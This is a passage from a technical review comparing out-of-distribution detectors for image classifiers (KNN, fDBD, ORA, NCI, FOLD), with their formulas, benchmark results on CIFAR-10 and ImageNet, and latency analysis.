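A small k makes the score sensitive to odd training images. Suppose a pickup truck slipped into CIFAR-10, which is supposed to contain none. A new photograph of a pickup might then be 0.2 from that stored image and 0.7 from its 50th neighbour, so it would look ID with k = 1 but not with k = 50. A very large k can make ID images look OOD. Each class has 5,000 training images, so with k above 5,000, the k nearest neighbours of even a typical cat must include images that aren't cats.

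The k-th distance is also an estimate of density. If n stored vectors have m features each, the estimated density of training images around a new image is

density ≈ k / (c · n · r_k^(m−1)),

where c is a constant. A short distance to the k-th neighbour therefore means a high density. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on r_k is equivalent to a threshold on the estimated probability that the image is ID, if OOD images are spread evenly over the regions where ID images are rare.

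The proof's error bound is too loose to show much about how good the density estimate is. It includes the term (k/n)^(1/(m−1)), which should be close to zero but is 0.987 for 50 neighbours among 50,000 vectors of 512 features. KNN probably works because real features vary in far fewer than 512 directions, which the bound doesn't account for.

Sun and colleagues chose k from ten values between 1 and 5,000, using a validation procedure that needs no test images. Their ablations, all on ImageNet, showed that the best k falls with the number of stored images, from 1,000 for the full training set to 10 for a random 1% of it. Averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbours worked about as well as the k-th distance alone. For k below 1,000, the choice barely affected speed, since the detector computes every distance anyway.

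### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

Three papers report KNN's FPR95 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with in-distribution samples as the positive class. One is *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which is by a different group from OpenOOD v1.5.

| OOD set | Sun and colleagues | Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Liu and Qin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 27.97% | 24.53% | 27.85% |
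| iSUN | 24.68% | 25.55% | 24.67% |
| Places365 | 47.84% | 50.90% | 44.56% |
| Textures | 26.74% | 27.57% | 37.57% |
| Average of the four | 31.81% | 32.14% | 33.66% |

All three papers report identical results for energy on iSUN and Textures, so they almost certainly share a trained classifier or some copied rows. The three columns are therefore not independent evidence, and the differences between them must come mostly from code and the choice of test images.

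The Textures row probably contains a misprint. Liu and Qin list an FPR95 of 37.57% and an AUROC of 94.71%, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues list an FPR95 of 27.57% with the same AUROC. If 27.57% is right, Liu and Qin's average FPR95 for KNN drops from 33.66% to 31.16%, and KNN trails the best detector in their table by 0.1 points instead of 2.6. The average AUROC stays at 94.15%.

On the same classifier, KNN's FPR95 is roughly half that of energy on house numbers, but slightly higher on Places365 (44.56% against 42.80%). KNN also has difficulty with the scenes in Places365, though it doesn't fail as badly on them as Mahalanobis distance does.

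In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues separately tested KNN on three newly trained classifiers. Its AUROC on near-OOD images was 90.64%, the highest of all the post-hoc detectors they tested, followed by RMDS at 89.80%. The gap of 0.84 points is about three times the larger of the two standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On far-OOD images, KNN reached 92.96%, half a point below ViM.

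This lead does not extend to larger datasets. On ImageNet, KNN's near-OOD AUROC was 71.10%, about five points below plain softmax confidence.

### Contrastive training

KNN performs much better when the network is trained with a supervised contrastive loss instead of the usual cross-entropy. Cross-entropy only requires that the last layer can separate the classes. Supervised contrastive training also shapes the feature space, pulling images of the same class together and pushing different classes apart. The tighter classes shorten the distances between ID images, so the threshold can be stricter. A linear classifier is fitted on the features after this training.

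Liu and Qin tested several detectors on both kinds of ResNet-18. SSD+ uses Mahalanobis distance on contrastive features, and fDBD measures distances to the classifier's decision boundaries.

| ID-positive FPR95, average of four sets | Cross-entropy | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| KNN (KNN+ with contrastive training) | 33.66% | 12.18% |
| fDBD | 31.09% | 11.85% |
| Mahalanobis distance (MDS, then SSD+) | 36.35% | 18.51% |

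All three detectors improve by roughly 18 to 21 points, so most of KNN+'s gain comes from the training rather than the nearest-neighbour search. Latency is nearly the same, at 1.93 ms for KNN+ and 1.95 ms for KNN.

The choice of score still affects detection accuracy. Sun and colleagues applied several older anomaly detectors to the same contrastive features. An isolation forest, which isolates unusual points by random splits, had an FPR95 of 65.49%, and local outlier factor, which also uses nearest-neighbour distances, had 40.06%. KNN+ had 11.07% on these five OOD sets.

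Sun and colleagues trained the contrastive network for 500 epochs and the ordinary one for 100, so some of the gain may come from the longer training. The contrastive network was also slightly more accurate as a classifier, at 95.07% against 94.21%.

The benefit is much less certain on near-OOD images. KNN+ still accepted 38.83% of CIFAR-100 images in Sun and colleagues' test. In OpenOOD v1.5, CIDER, a method with a related contrastive loss, reached an AUROC of 90.71% on near-OOD and 94.71% on far-OOD. Plain KNN on an ordinary network was 1.75 points behind on far-OOD but only 0.07 behind on near-OOD. An operator with a finished classifier would have to retrain it to get any benefit, losing the main convenience of a post-hoc detector.

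### Adding test images to the memory

AdaODD, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, improves KNN without retraining. It adds the feature vectors of images to its memory as it runs. On CIFAR-10, vectors from images it confidently rejects get a weight of 5, and the detector multiplies the distance to each stored vector by that vector's weight. A new image that resembles a rejected one therefore gets a larger distance and is more likely to be rejected.

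On the ordinary ResNet-18, this cut the average FPR95 over five OOD sets from 30.77% to 7.24%. The time per image rose from 4.97 to 5.84 ms.

The gain depends on OOD images resembling each other. The detector can learn what house numbers look like from a test set of 26,032 of them, and Lee and Kang's experiments show how much a detector can gain by recognising a dataset. A detector on a camera that sees only one unfamiliar object of each kind would gain far less. Mistakes can also accumulate, because wrongly rejecting one cat image makes the detector more likely to reject similar ones.

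### Why a small amount of arithmetic takes so long

For vectors of length 1, each distance can be computed from a dot product, which takes 512 multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition each). Searching all 50,000 training vectors takes 50,000 × 512 = 25.6 million multiply-adds.

The usual version of ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, whose first layer keeps the full 32×32 resolution, takes about 555 million multiply-adds per forward pass. The nearest-neighbour search adds under 5% to that, but in Liu and Qin's test it raised the time per image from 0.53 to 1.95 ms.

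Part of the explanation is memory traffic. A convolution reuses each weight at many positions in the image, up to 1,024 in the early layers, while the search uses each stored number once per image. For a single image, the processor has to read all 102 megabytes of stored features. The network takes up about 45 megabytes, based on the 11.17 million parameters reported in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). A Tesla T4 reads roughly 300 gigabytes per second, so reading the stored features takes about 0.34 ms. The multiply-adds would take less than 0.01 ms at the T4's peak speed.

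That leaves about 1 ms of the added 1.42 ms to explain. Picking the 50 smallest of 50,000 distances takes some of that time, and the software may account for more. Sun and colleagues used an exact index from Faiss, a library for nearest-neighbour search, and that index runs on the CPU unless the programmer moves it to the GPU. If Liu and Qin used it unchanged, every image's features had to be moved from the GPU to the slower CPU.

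Other measurements also suggest that the implementation matters more to latency than the amount of arithmetic. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports that a full ImageNet search takes 64% as much arithmetic as a ResNet-50 forward pass. The other percentages follow from the number of stored features.

| Search | Numbers stored | Arithmetic, share of forward pass | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
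| All of CIFAR-10 (Liu and Qin) | 25.6 million | 4.6% | 1.42 ms |
| All of CIFAR-10 (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | 25.6 million | 4.6% | 0.16 ms |
| 1% of ImageNet (Sun and colleagues) | 26.2 million | 0.6% | 0.00 ms |
| All of ImageNet (Sun and colleagues) | 2,624 million | 64% | 3.27 ms |

The first three searches are almost the same size, but their added times range from nothing measurable to 1.42 ms. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how much longer KNN took than the energy detector on a machine with V100 GPUs, also using Faiss. Their energy detector took 4.81 ms, about nine times as long as Liu and Qin's, so the two experiments must differ in more than the GPU.

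Sun and colleagues' low latency figures are probably due to batching. Reading all 10.5 gigabytes of ImageNet features in 3.27 ms would require 3.2 terabytes per second, faster than the GPUs generally available at the time could manage. But a detector that scores many images together can read the features once for the whole batch.

KNN can still be relatively slow on a faster GPU. *TriScore* (2026) timed detectors on CIFAR-10 with an H100, which is far more powerful than the T4. KNN took 5.8 times as long as the TriScore detector, which is slower than scores that need only one forward pass.

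### Storing fewer images

The simplest way to shorten the search is to store only a random sample of the training images. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues kept 1% and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, which cut the total time from 10.31 to 7.04 ms, the same as for softmax confidence. Liu and Qin list Sun and colleagues' FPR95 as rising from 53.97% to 54.32%, but Sun and colleagues reported 54.68% for the full search, so the sample does slightly better. With contrastive training, FPR95 rose by less than a point, from 38.47% to 39.18%.

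Sun and colleagues did not test subsampling on CIFAR-10, and the same settings would not carry over. A 1% sample of the training set is 500 images, and reducing k = 50 in proportion gives 0.5, below the minimum of 1. A 10% sample with k = 5 would be more sensible and would need only 10 megabytes.

The closest test to CIFAR-10 used CIFAR-100, which also has 50,000 training images. *From Global to Local* (2023) introduced MODE, a nearest-neighbour detector that compares images at several scales, and ran it with 5%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the training images in each class. Searching the full set took 1.51 ms per image on an RTX 3090. Searching smaller samples was faster and did not severely reduce accuracy.

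More varied data may need more stored features. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) used nearest neighbours to find unfamiliar objects in driving scenes, and accuracy was still rising at a million stored vectors. Once the sample was large enough, random sampling worked about as well as choosing vectors to cover the feature space. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and one main object per image, so using a small sample should reduce accuracy less than it does on street scenes.

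### Approximate search

Another option is to keep all the images but compare them less exactly. *Fast Distance-based Anomaly Detection in Images Using an Inception-like Autoencoder* (2020) describes two common techniques. Locality-sensitive hashing puts stored vectors that are probably similar into the same bucket and searches only the buckets that match the new image. Product quantisation splits each vector into groups of features and replaces each group with the nearest of a few typical patterns.

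For example, 512 features could form 64 groups of eight, with 256 typical patterns per group. Each group then takes one byte per image, so the 50,000 images need 3.2 megabytes instead of 102, plus half a megabyte for the patterns. For a new image, the detector computes the squared distance from each group of features to that group's 256 patterns, which takes 131,072 multiply-adds in total. It can then estimate the squared distance to each stored image by looking up 64 of these numbers and adding them.

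Errors from approximate search should do little harm to KNN, because the score depends only on the distance to the 50th neighbour, not on which image that neighbour is. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) reports that approximate search added little time to a forward pass through ResNet-101, a much larger network than ResNet-18. Sun and colleagues mention that approximate search can handle billions of images in milliseconds, but they used an exact index in their experiments, so their CIFAR-10 results don't show how approximation affects accuracy.

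### Replacing the images with prototypes

A prototype is a single vector that stands for many training images, such as a class average. For normalised vectors, the link to KNN is simple. If q is the new image's vector and m is the average of a class's stored vectors, then

average squared distance from q to the class = 2 − 2 q · m.

One dot product thus gives the same answer as averaging the squared distances to all 5,000 images of a class. A prototype behaves like KNN with the whole class as neighbours. KNN on ImageNet is close to this because its best k, 1,000, is nearly the number of training images per class.

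Prototypes have published tests on CIFAR-10, unlike random samples and approximate search. In *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) scored each image by the cosine similarity between its features and the nearest class average. On a DenseNet and six older OOD sets, the ten class averages gave an ID-positive FPR95 of 18.23% and an AUROC of 96.40%. KNN did slightly better, with 16.61% and 96.71%. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the class averages had the higher AUROC, 89.11% against 87.56%.

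*Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (2020) found a similarly small loss when one CIFAR-10 class is normal and the other nine are anomalies. Searching all the training images gave an AUROC of 92.52%. Replacing them with one to ten cluster centres gave 91.64% to 92.00%, and using more centres did not consistently help.

Comparing an image with ten averages of 512 features takes 5,120 multiply-adds, as many as the classifier's last layer, and storing the averages takes 20 kilobytes. Using them instead of the full search removes nearly all of KNN's computation and storage, but raised FPR95 by about 1.6 points in Nguyen and colleagues' test. Their six OOD sets contained house numbers, textures and scenes, and some probably had resizing artefacts. They did not test CIFAR-10 prototypes on near-OOD images, where the full search has its clearest lead.

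## Distance to the decision boundary (fDBD)

Comparing an image with ten class averages is far faster than searching 50,000 training images. fDBD (fast decision boundary based detector) stores only one average, taken over all the training features, and gets everything else from the classifier's last layer. Liu and Qin designed it to match the accuracy of KNN and other feature-space detectors without their added latency, with self-driving cars in mind. They reasoned that the classifier's decision boundaries, the surfaces in feature space where the predicted class changes, already reflect the training images, so a detector should not need to model those images separately.

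fDBD is based on the expectation that ID features lie further from the decision boundaries than OOD features, because a classifier tends to classify the kinds of images it was trained on more decisively. Demirel, Fumero and Locatello (2024) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles*, using a small network trained on handwritten digits. Digits lay further from the boundary, as expected, at an average distance of 5.86 (standard deviation 0.62) compared with 4.77 (0.82) for pictures of clothing, but the two groups overlapped.

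### The distance and its lower bound

Let z be an image's feature vector and p the class that the classifier predicts for it. The last layer gives each class c the logit ℓ_c = w_c · z + b_c, where w_c is the class's row of weights and b_c its constant. The region of class c contains all feature vectors for which c has the highest logit. Liu and Qin define the distance from z to class c as the length of the smallest change in the features that would make the classifier predict c:

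D(z, c) = the smallest ‖z − z′‖ over all z′ in the region of class c

To lie in that region, z′ must give c a higher logit than each of the nine other classes. Liu and Qin drop eight of these conditions and require only that c beats p. The points where c and p tie form a flat surface, and the distance from z to that surface has a simple formula:

D̃(z, c) = (ℓ_p − ℓ_c) / ‖w_p − w_c‖

Dropping conditions can only enlarge the region, so D̃ is never greater than the true distance.

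The formula is exact for the class c whose tie surface is nearest to z. The shortest line from z to that surface crosses no other tie surface on the way, because the others are farther away. At the end of the line, c therefore ties with p and no other class scores higher, so that point is on the edge of c's region and the true distance is at most D̃. For the other eight classes, the line may enter a third class's region before it reaches the tie surface, and then the true distance is greater than D̃.

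The forward pass has already produced the logits, and an operator can compute the 45 possible values of ‖w_p − w_c‖ (one for each pair of classes) during setup. Each distance then takes one subtraction and one division.

### An example with three classes

Suppose a classifier has two features and three classes. The class weights are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), with no constants, and the training features average (0, 0). The classifier assigns all three points below to class 1.

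| Features | Logits | Distance to class 2 | Distance to class 3 | Average distance | Distance from the mean | Average divided by distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 4, 1, −5 | 3/√2 = 2.12 | 9/√5 = 4.02 | 3.07 | 4.12 | 0.75 |
| (4, 3) | 4, 3, −7 | 1/√2 = 0.71 | 11/√5 = 4.92 | 2.81 | 5 | 0.56 |
| (8, 6) | 8, 6, −14 | 2/√2 = 1.41 | 22/√5 = 9.84 | 5.63 | 10 | 0.56 |

The point (4, 3) is much closer to class 2 than (4, 1) is, but also further from class 3, so their average distances are similar. Dividing by the distance from the mean separates them more clearly. The point (8, 6) lies in the same direction as (4, 3) but twice as far out. It has the largest average distance of the three, although class 1's lead over class 2 is proportionally no larger than at (4, 3). After the division, (8, 6) and (4, 3) get the same score.

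The formula also underestimates one distance in the second row, the 4.92 to class 3. The shortest line from (4, 3) to the surface where classes 1 and 3 tie ends at (−0.4, 0.8), where class 2 has the highest logit. The nearest point of class 3's region is its corner at (0, 0), which is 5 away, so 4.92 is 1.6% too low.

### Why fDBD divides by the distance from the mean

Liu and Qin grouped features from a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 by their distance from the training mean. The average distance to the boundaries grew from group to group, for ID and OOD images alike. An OOD image far from the mean could therefore lie as far from the boundaries as an ID image close to the mean. Within each group, ID and OOD images were easier to tell apart. The fDBD score approximates a comparison within groups:

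fDBD(z) = (1/9) × Σ D̃(z, c) / ‖z − μ‖

The sum runs over the nine classes other than p, and μ is the average of the training features. A high score means ID.

"Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector" measured the benefit of dividing the boundary distance by the distance from the mean, using an ImageNet ResNet-50 and four OOD sets. The average AUROC was 86.5% for the boundary distance alone, 51.8% for the distance from the mean alone, and 89.3% for the ratio. The largest gain was on textures, from 86.8% to 92.1%.

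Liu and Qin attribute fDBD's advantage over softmax confidence and energy to the extra information in the feature space. The boundary distances contain none of it, because the formula needs only the logits and some fixed weights. If all the weight differences had the same length, W, the average distance would be

(10/9) × (maximum logit − average logit) / W,

which ranks images in the same way as ODIN's softmax at a high temperature. Energy, another score based only on logits, had an average AUROC of 86.2% on the same ImageNet test, almost the same as the undivided distance. Any information beyond the logits must enter through ‖z − μ‖.

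The theoretical argument for the ratio is weaker than the experimental evidence. Liu and Qin model each class as a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, and place the class means symmetrically around the overall mean. Every decision boundary then passes through the overall mean, so moving a feature vector straight away from that mean increases its distance to the boundary in proportion to its distance from the mean. They also prove that ID features lie further from the nearest boundary than OOD features at the same distance from the overall mean, but they count features as ID only within 2σ of a class mean. With 512 features, nearly all draws from such a Gaussian lie about √512 × σ = 22.6σ from its centre, so the proof excludes almost all the ID features that the model would generate.

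### Which boundaries to use

Averaging the distances to all nine boundaries works better than using only the nearest ones. Liu and Qin averaged the k smallest distances on CIFAR-10, and detection accuracy improved as k rose to nine. The distance to the nearest boundary is a poor detector by itself, even though the formula is exact for that boundary.

Demirel and colleagues proposed a variant called ORA that uses angles. They draw a triangle between the training mean, the feature vector and the closest point on a tie surface. By the law of sines,

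D̃(z, c) / ‖z − μ‖ = sin θ / sin α,

where θ is the angle at the mean and α the angle at the tie surface. They argue that sin α is nearly the same for ID and OOD images and so only adds noise. ORA keeps θ alone, and takes the largest of the nine angles instead of their average.

Their own results suggest that sin α does little harm. The table gives ID-positive FPR95 and AUROC, averaged over the four older OOD sets, for a ResNet-18 with contrastive training.

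| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| fDBD | 11.85% | 97.60% |
| ORA, average angle | 11.84% | 97.59% |
| ORA, largest angle | 10.97% | 97.67% |
| ORA, smallest angle | 32.02% | 95.23% |

With the average angle, ORA is almost identical to fDBD, so its small advantage comes from taking the largest angle. The two are likely so similar because sin α is close to 1. If the training mean lies on a tie surface, α is a right angle and sin α equals 1. CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images in each class, so the mean probably gives all ten classes similar logits and lies close to every tie surface.

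Taking the largest angle also has a drawback. In the three-class example, it would rank the ambiguous point (4, 3) above (4, 1), because (4, 3) is further from class 3 relative to its distance from the mean. On the ordinarily trained ResNet-18, ORA barely improved on fDBD, with an FPR95 of 30.86% against 31.09% and an AUROC of 94.21% against 94.20%.

### The formula against an iterative search

To find out how much accuracy the formula gives up, Liu and Qin compared it with an attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017. The attack looks for the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier choose a given class. Liu and Qin applied it to the features instead of the pixels, so each step runs only the last layer. It tries to minimise

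‖z′ − z‖² + a × (the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds class c's logit),

where the second term disappears once the classifier predicts c. If the constant a is too small, the search may never reach class c, and if it is too large, the search may settle on a point further away than necessary. Liu and Qin started with a = 2 and allowed three rounds to adjust it, each with up to 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.005. The search reached the target class in almost every case.

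The search can only overestimate the distance, because any point it finds in class c's region is at least as far away as the nearest one. The formula can only underestimate it, so the true distance lies between the two estimates. These differed by less than 1.5%, so the formula's error was below 1.5%.

Classification took 0.53 ms per image with or without the formula, while the iterative search took 992.2 ms. The main text compares these times directly, but an appendix gives 992.2 ms as the time per image per class. Searching in sequence for the nine classes other than the predicted one would take about 8.9 seconds per image.

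An exact calculation need not be nearly this slow. Liu and Qin used an iterative attack because they considered the class regions non-convex. With a linear last layer, however, each region is defined by nine linear inequalities, so it is always convex. Finding its nearest point is a quadratic programme, a standard problem with fast solvers. That point differs from z only by a combination of nine weight differences, which leaves nine unknowns instead of 512. The attack is a general-purpose method. If it ran all 1,500 steps, each took about 0.66 ms. The main calculation in each step is the last layer's 5,120 multiplications, so most of the time probably went on software overhead. An exact solver would still gain little because the formula's error is so small.

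### Level with KNN on the older test sets

Liu and Qin found that fDBD had the best average FPR95 and AUROC of the seven detectors they compared on a ResNet-18 with standard training, and that it added no measurable latency. The FPR95 figures below treat in-distribution images as the positive class.

| OOD set | fDBD FPR95 | KNN FPR95 | fDBD AUROC | KNN AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 22.58% | 27.85% | 96.07% | 95.52% |
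| iSUN | 23.96% | 24.67% | 95.85% | 95.52% |
| Places365 | 46.59% | 44.56% | 90.40% | 90.85% |
| Textures | 31.24% | 37.57% | 94.48% | 94.71% |
| Average | 31.09% | 33.66% | 94.20% | 94.15% |

Correcting the probable misprint in KNN's Textures figure lowers KNN's average FPR95 to 31.16%, level with fDBD's. On the DenseNet, KNN was slightly ahead, with an FPR95 of 18.25% against 18.52% and an AUROC of 96.55% against 96.19%. fDBD's advantage in these tests was speed. It took 0.53 ms on the ResNet-18 against 1.95 ms for KNN, and 0.88 ms on the DenseNet against 1.86 ms.

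The amount of arithmetic is consistent with these timings. Finding the distance from the mean takes 512 multiplications, a tenth of what the last layer needs. The mean and the 45 weight differences take up about 2 kilobytes, compared with 102 megabytes for KNN. fDBD has no settings to tune, although computing the mean requires running the training images through the network once.

fDBD also did well in CIFAR tests by Guo and colleagues, which used six OOD sets. It ranked second to their own detector, and ahead of KNN, on both a DenseNet and a WideResNet.

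### Behind KNN on OpenOOD

In their neural-collapse paper, Liu and Qin tested fDBD on the OpenOOD ResNet-18 and the benchmark's six OOD sets. fDBD averaged 45.54% FPR95 and 89.36% AUROC, against 27.38% and 92.18% for KNN. KNN's six FPR95 figures average 27.52%, not 27.38%, and Park and colleagues also report 27.52%. fDBD had a lower AUROC than KNN on all six sets, and its average AUROC was also below the 89.83% of softmax confidence.

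KNN also leads in AUROC, so the FPR95 convention can't be the whole explanation. The other possible causes are the test sets, the trained network and the code. Liu and Qin also ran both detectors on both groups of test sets with a DenseNet, which helps to separate the effect of the test sets from that of the network.

| Classifier | OOD sets | fDBD AUROC | KNN AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Qin's ResNet-18 | Older four | 94.20% | 94.15% |
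| OpenOOD ResNet-18 | OpenOOD six | 89.36% | 92.18% |
| DenseNet | Older four | 96.19% | 96.55% |
| DenseNet | OpenOOD six | 94.27% | 93.63% |

With the DenseNet, fDBD beats KNN on the OpenOOD sets by 0.6 points. It leads on both near-OOD sets, with 89.98% against 88.75% on CIFAR-100 and 92.04% against 90.78% on Tiny ImageNet. This suggests that the OpenOOD sets are not simply harder for fDBD than for KNN.

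The two ResNet-18 experiments share three OOD sets (SVHN, Places365 and Textures), which allow a more direct comparison. The averages below come from the two papers by Liu and Qin.

| Average AUROC on the three shared sets | Liu and Qin's ResNet-18 | OpenOOD ResNet-18 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.5% | 90.1% | +0.6 |
| Energy | 90.6% | 90.2% | −0.4 |
| ViM | 93.7% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
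| KNN | 93.7% | 92.5% | −1.2 |
| fDBD | 93.7% | 89.7% | −4.0 |

The other four detectors score about the same on the two networks, while fDBD loses four points. Most of the loss comes from SVHN, where its AUROC falls from 96.07% to 87.45%. With the OpenOOD network, KNN leads fDBD by 2.8 points on the shared sets, the same margin as over all six sets, so the choice of test sets explains almost none of the reversal.

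A general fault in the later code is unlikely, because fDBD's AUROC with the DenseNet differs by less than 0.7 points between the papers on each of the three shared sets. Liu and Qin ran fDBD themselves but copied the KNN results from OpenOOD. This probably doesn't matter much either, because when they ran KNN themselves on ImageNet, they got an AUROC of 82.43%, against OpenOOD's 82.55%.

The remaining possible explanations are the trained network and a problem in running fDBD on it. The two ResNet-18s had different learning-rate schedules, but it is unclear how that could hurt fDBD so much more than KNN. Guo and colleagues suggest that fDBD needs well-clustered training features, because its performance dropped considerably when they moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 with the same type of network. But Liu and Qin describe the features of the OpenOOD CIFAR-10 network as strongly clustered.

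fDBD's low score on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 networks is more surprising because Park and colleagues raised the average AUROC of softmax confidence on them from 89.83% to 92.01% just by dividing each feature vector by its length. fDBD's division by the distance from the mean also removes the effect of scale, so one would expect it to help too. An error specific to this run, such as a training mean computed from differently processed images, could produce the same pattern as an unfavourable network.

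Liu and Qin give no standard deviation for fDBD, so its variation across training runs is also unknown. Running fDBD and KNN with the same script on both ResNet-18s, including all three of OpenOOD's training runs, would distinguish between these explanations. Without that comparison, fDBD's results on the older sets don't guarantee that it will match KNN on another CIFAR-10 network.

### A separate run with pytorch-ood

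pytorch-ood, a software library of OOD detectors, provides a comparison by a different group. According to pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.fdbd*, its version uses the same formula, with the sign reversed so that a high score means OOD. The results below come from pytorch-ood's *CIFAR 10*, a benchmark script published with its output.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
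| Energy | 93.11% | 31.14% |
| KNN | 92.67% | 29.49% |
| ViM | 92.31% | 29.48% |
| fDBD | 91.82% | 35.72% |
| Softmax confidence | 91.41% | 29.93% |

KNN beats fDBD here too, but by 0.85 points of AUROC instead of 2.8. fDBD has a slightly higher AUROC than softmax confidence but a clearly worse FPR95. This FPR95 probably treats OOD samples as the positive class, since softmax confidence has a better FPR95 than energy despite a lower AUROC, as it does in OpenOOD.

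The setup differs from both of Liu and Qin's experiments. The classifier is a WideResNet with published weights, and the figures are averages over nine OOD sets: Textures, Places365, CIFAR-100, MNIST, FashionMNIST, and both the cropped and the shrunken versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet. They exclude SVHN, on which fDBD lost the most in the OpenOOD test. The shrunken sets may contain the resizing artefacts that make detection easier. The script uses one trained network, leaves KNN at the library's default settings and does not measure latency.

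At least one entry in the full results looks broken. GradNorm has an AUROC of exactly 50% and an FPR95 of exactly 100%, as a detector would if it gave every image the same score. This doesn't affect fDBD or KNN directly, but it suggests that nobody checked every row closely. The library also has a script that runs both detectors on the six OOD sets of Zhang and colleagues with the same WideResNet, but the documentation doesn't include results. Running the script would show whether fDBD trails KNN on those sets with a third type of network.

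## Recent detectors that need one forward pass: NCI, FOLD and normalised features

fDBD adds almost no latency, but on the OpenOOD networks its AUROC was almost three points below KNN's. The newer detectors below also score an image from a single forward pass. Researchers have tested all of them on OpenOOD's trained ResNet-18s, so their CIFAR-10 figures are easier to compare than most. Every FPR95 in this section counts OOD images as positive.

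### NCI and neural collapse

Liu and Qin based their detector NCI on neural collapse, a pattern that emerges in the penultimate features when training continues long after the classifier labels every training image correctly. It has four parts:

- The features of all training images in a class converge to one point, the class average.
- Seen from the mean of all training features, the class averages lie at equal distances and equal angles. With ten classes the angle is about 96°, which is as far apart as ten directions can be.
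- Each class's row of weights in the last layer points from the overall mean towards that class's average.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class whose average is nearest.

For a training image with features z and predicted class p, the vector z − μ from the overall mean therefore ends up as a multiple of the weights w_p. Finished classifiers rarely reach full collapse, but Liu and Qin argue that the tendency towards it is enough. They expect ID images to line up with the weights of their predicted class, and OOD images, which had no part in training, to line up less well. Their projection score measures this:

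projection score = w_p · (z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖ = ‖w_p‖ × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the weights and the centred features. If w_p has length 2, an image at 20° scores 1.88 and one at 60° scores 1. Classes with longer weight vectors tend to have larger decision regions, and the factor ‖w_p‖ allows wider angles for these classes. In an ImageNet test with photographs of plants and animals as the OOD set, the projection score reached an AUROC of 92.67%, compared with 90.43% for the cosine alone.

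The projection score is closely related to fDBD. Under complete collapse, all weight vectors have the same length and add up to zero, so the two scores rank images identically. They also need similar amounts of computation. The forward pass has already computed w_p · z, so the detector only has to subtract a stored constant and divide by the distance from the mean. On a Tesla T4, NCI took 0.54 ms per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.53 ms for softmax confidence and 1.95 ms for KNN.

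NCI adds a second term, a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the features. Class averages can only be far apart if the feature vectors are long, and nothing in training lengthens those of OOD images. Liu and Qin choose the constant from four values, using images of random noise in place of OOD images. On ImageNet the term raised AUROC from 84.41% to 88.56%. Adding it to KNN's score raised AUROC there from 82.43% to 86.37% at the best of the four values. On CIFAR-10 the term made almost no difference, with an AUROC of 90.47% without it and 90.46% with it.

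That 90.46% is well below KNN's 92.18%, and NCI's FPR95 of 36.27% is about nine points worse than KNN's. On street numbers, NCI scored slightly below softmax confidence (90.80% against 91.46%). But on a ResNet-18 that Liu and Qin trained themselves, NCI beat softmax confidence on street numbers by 94.44% to 91.27% after only 50 epochs. fDBD also did worse on street numbers when Liu and Qin moved to the OpenOOD network. This makes the network a more likely cause than a fault specific to fDBD, although a wrongly computed training mean would hurt both detectors. On a DenseNet, NCI's FPR95 was better than KNN's (21.12% against 24.84%).

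NCI looks stronger once ImageNet is included. Its AUROC averaged over CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is 89.51%, compared with 87.38% for KNN, which does poorly on ImageNet, and 88.15% for SCALE, which does poorly on CIFAR-10. This average is useful for choosing one default detector for many classifiers, but it isn't a reason to prefer NCI on a CIFAR-10 classifier like OpenOOD's.

Retraining changes the result far more than the choice between these scores does. With T2FNorm, a method that normalises features during training, NCI rose from 88.79% to 92.72% on near-OOD and from 91.30% to 97.56% on far-OOD.

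### FOLD and the curvature of the energy

Park and colleagues, who published FOLD in June 2026, found that a network's loss is much more sharply curved with respect to its parameters for OOD images than for ID images. On CIFAR-10, their measure of total curvature was about seven times as high for near-OOD images as for ID images. Computing it over millions of parameters takes too long for a detector, so FOLD uses the curvature of the energy with respect to the penultimate features.

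The calculation is short. Let p_i be the softmax probability of class i and w_i its weights. The second derivatives of the energy with respect to the logits are p_i(1 − p_i) for a single logit and −p_i p_j for a pair. Because the last layer is linear, the chain rule turns these into a matrix of second derivatives with respect to the features, called the feature Hessian:

Hessian = Σ p_i w_i w_iᵀ − (Σ p_i w_i)(Σ p_i w_i)ᵀ

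FOLD's score is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries:

trace = Σ p_i‖w_i‖² − ‖Σ p_i w_i‖²

A high trace indicates that the input is OOD. For two classes whose weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the trace is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5 when they are equal. The trace is zero when the classifier is certain.

The trace is the variance of the weight vector when one draws a class at random according to the probabilities. If all weight vectors have the same length and the same angle between every pair, as under neural collapse, the trace is proportional to 1 − Σ p_i². FOLD then measures only how widely the classifier spreads its probabilities, much as softmax confidence does. An ablation supports this reading for CIFAR-10. When Park and colleagues replaced the trace with 1 − Σ p_i², AUROC was 92.52%, against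 92.46% for FOLD. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, including the weights raised AUROC from 86.35% to 88.65%.

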